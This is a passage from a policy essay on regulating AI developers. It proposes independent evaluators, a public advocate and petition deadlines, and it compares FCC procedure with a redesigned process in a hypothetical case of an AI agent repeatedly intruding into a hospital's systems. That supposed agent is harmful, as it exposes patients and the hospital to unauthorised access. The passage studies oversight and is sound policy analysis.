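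Accreditation would achieve little if the developer could end the evaluator's access after an unwelcome petition. The law would have to guarantee access for a fixed period and require the regulator, rather than the developer, to choose and pay the evaluator. Capture would still be likely, because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of researchers. Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside companies would help evaluators learn more but make capture more likely, since people find it hard to accuse colleagues they see every day. Giving more evaluators deep access would also give spies more targets.

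A public advocate would be an official inside the regulator, with a separate staff and the power to demand documents, whose duty was to argue for users and bystanders. California has a similar body, the Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the CPUC and works alongside TURN. An advocate could have investigated WLBT when the FCC did not, and could take over a case after a victim settles. An advocate could also ask whether other hospitals had suffered the same intrusions as Tri-County, which Tri-County has no way to find out.

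But the advocate would still be a government official, and a president who can dismiss the commissioners could probably dismiss the advocate too. A developer might also find it easier to win over one office than many citizens' groups. The advocate could not easily sue its own agency, so outside petitioners would still be needed when a case had to go to court. The advocate would most help people who have real evidence but no lawyer.

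### Deadlines and appeals

These measures would do little if the regulator could ignore a petition, as the FCC has ignored the appeal over Fox's Philadelphia station. An AI law should say that if the regulator misses its deadline, the petition counts as denied and the petitioner may go to court at once. The regulator could then no longer avoid judicial review by not answering. A missed deadline should not count as approval of the developer's precautions, and the court should be able to order the regulator to give its reasons within a few weeks.

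A regulator facing a short deadline may dismiss a complicated petition that deserved more time. A developer can also use up most of the period by producing documents late, so the deadline should stop running while the documents are overdue. Constitutional rules on standing would still keep some petitioners out of court.

### One complaint under two sets of rules

Suppose the Tri-County intrusions of 3 March and 9 May happen in 2028, and Halden's repair in June does not fully work, but Tri-County cannot know this.

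The middle column of the table applies the FCC's procedure, with a staff decision and an appeal that take as long as they did in the Fox case. The right-hand column gives assumed dates for a process with yearly renewal, petitions on new evidence and the other devices.

| Step | FCC rules | Redesigned process |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Tri-County complains, but nobody has to rule | Halden must enter each intrusion in a public register within 15 days; by 25 May it has entered neither |
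| Petition | 20 November 2028, shortly before the licence expires | 1 June 2028, on the sworn logs and the missing reports |
| Former employee | A newspaper quotation, which the regulator ignores | Sealed affidavit about the unfinished tests, 5 June |
| Halden's answer | 20 December: it blames the customer's settings and says it has fixed the fault | 15 June: the same |
| Access to records | None without a hearing | 22 June: the regulator finds a prima facie case and opens the test records to Tri-County's expert |
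| Independent check | None | 10 July: an accredited evaluator tries the agent on a copy of the system and gets in |
| Decision | 2 June 2030: staff deny the petition without a hearing | 3 August 2028: after a short hearing, six months' probation and a ban on using the agent in hospitals until it passes the missing tests |
| Appeal | 5 July 2030, to the commissioners, who have not ruled by 1 December 2031 | To a court, by 2 September 2028 |

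Under the FCC's rules, three years after filing, Tri-County is still waiting for a ruling it can appeal in court, and Halden has probably replaced the agent several times. The redesigned process takes 63 days. The evaluator's test makes the biggest difference because it contradicts Halden's claim to have fixed the fault. Nobody checks that claim under the FCC's rules.

If the repair had worked, the evaluator would have failed to get in, and the regulator could have dismissed most of the petition and explained why. Halden would still have had to explain the missing reports and the unfinished tests. It would also have spent two months on the case and shown its test records to an outsider, but its agent would have stayed on the market during that time.

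A decision in sixty-three days is probably optimistic. The NRC has decades of experience with hearings, and it hopes to finish its simplest cases in about six months. At that speed Tri-County would get its decision around 1 December 2028, a month before Halden's licence expired, but patients would be exposed to the fault for about four months longer. The regulator could limit the harm by ordering Halden to keep the agent out of hospital systems as soon as the evaluator's test succeeded on 10 July. That power would need a short time limit and immediate court review, because an official could use it just as quickly against a developer who had annoyed the president.
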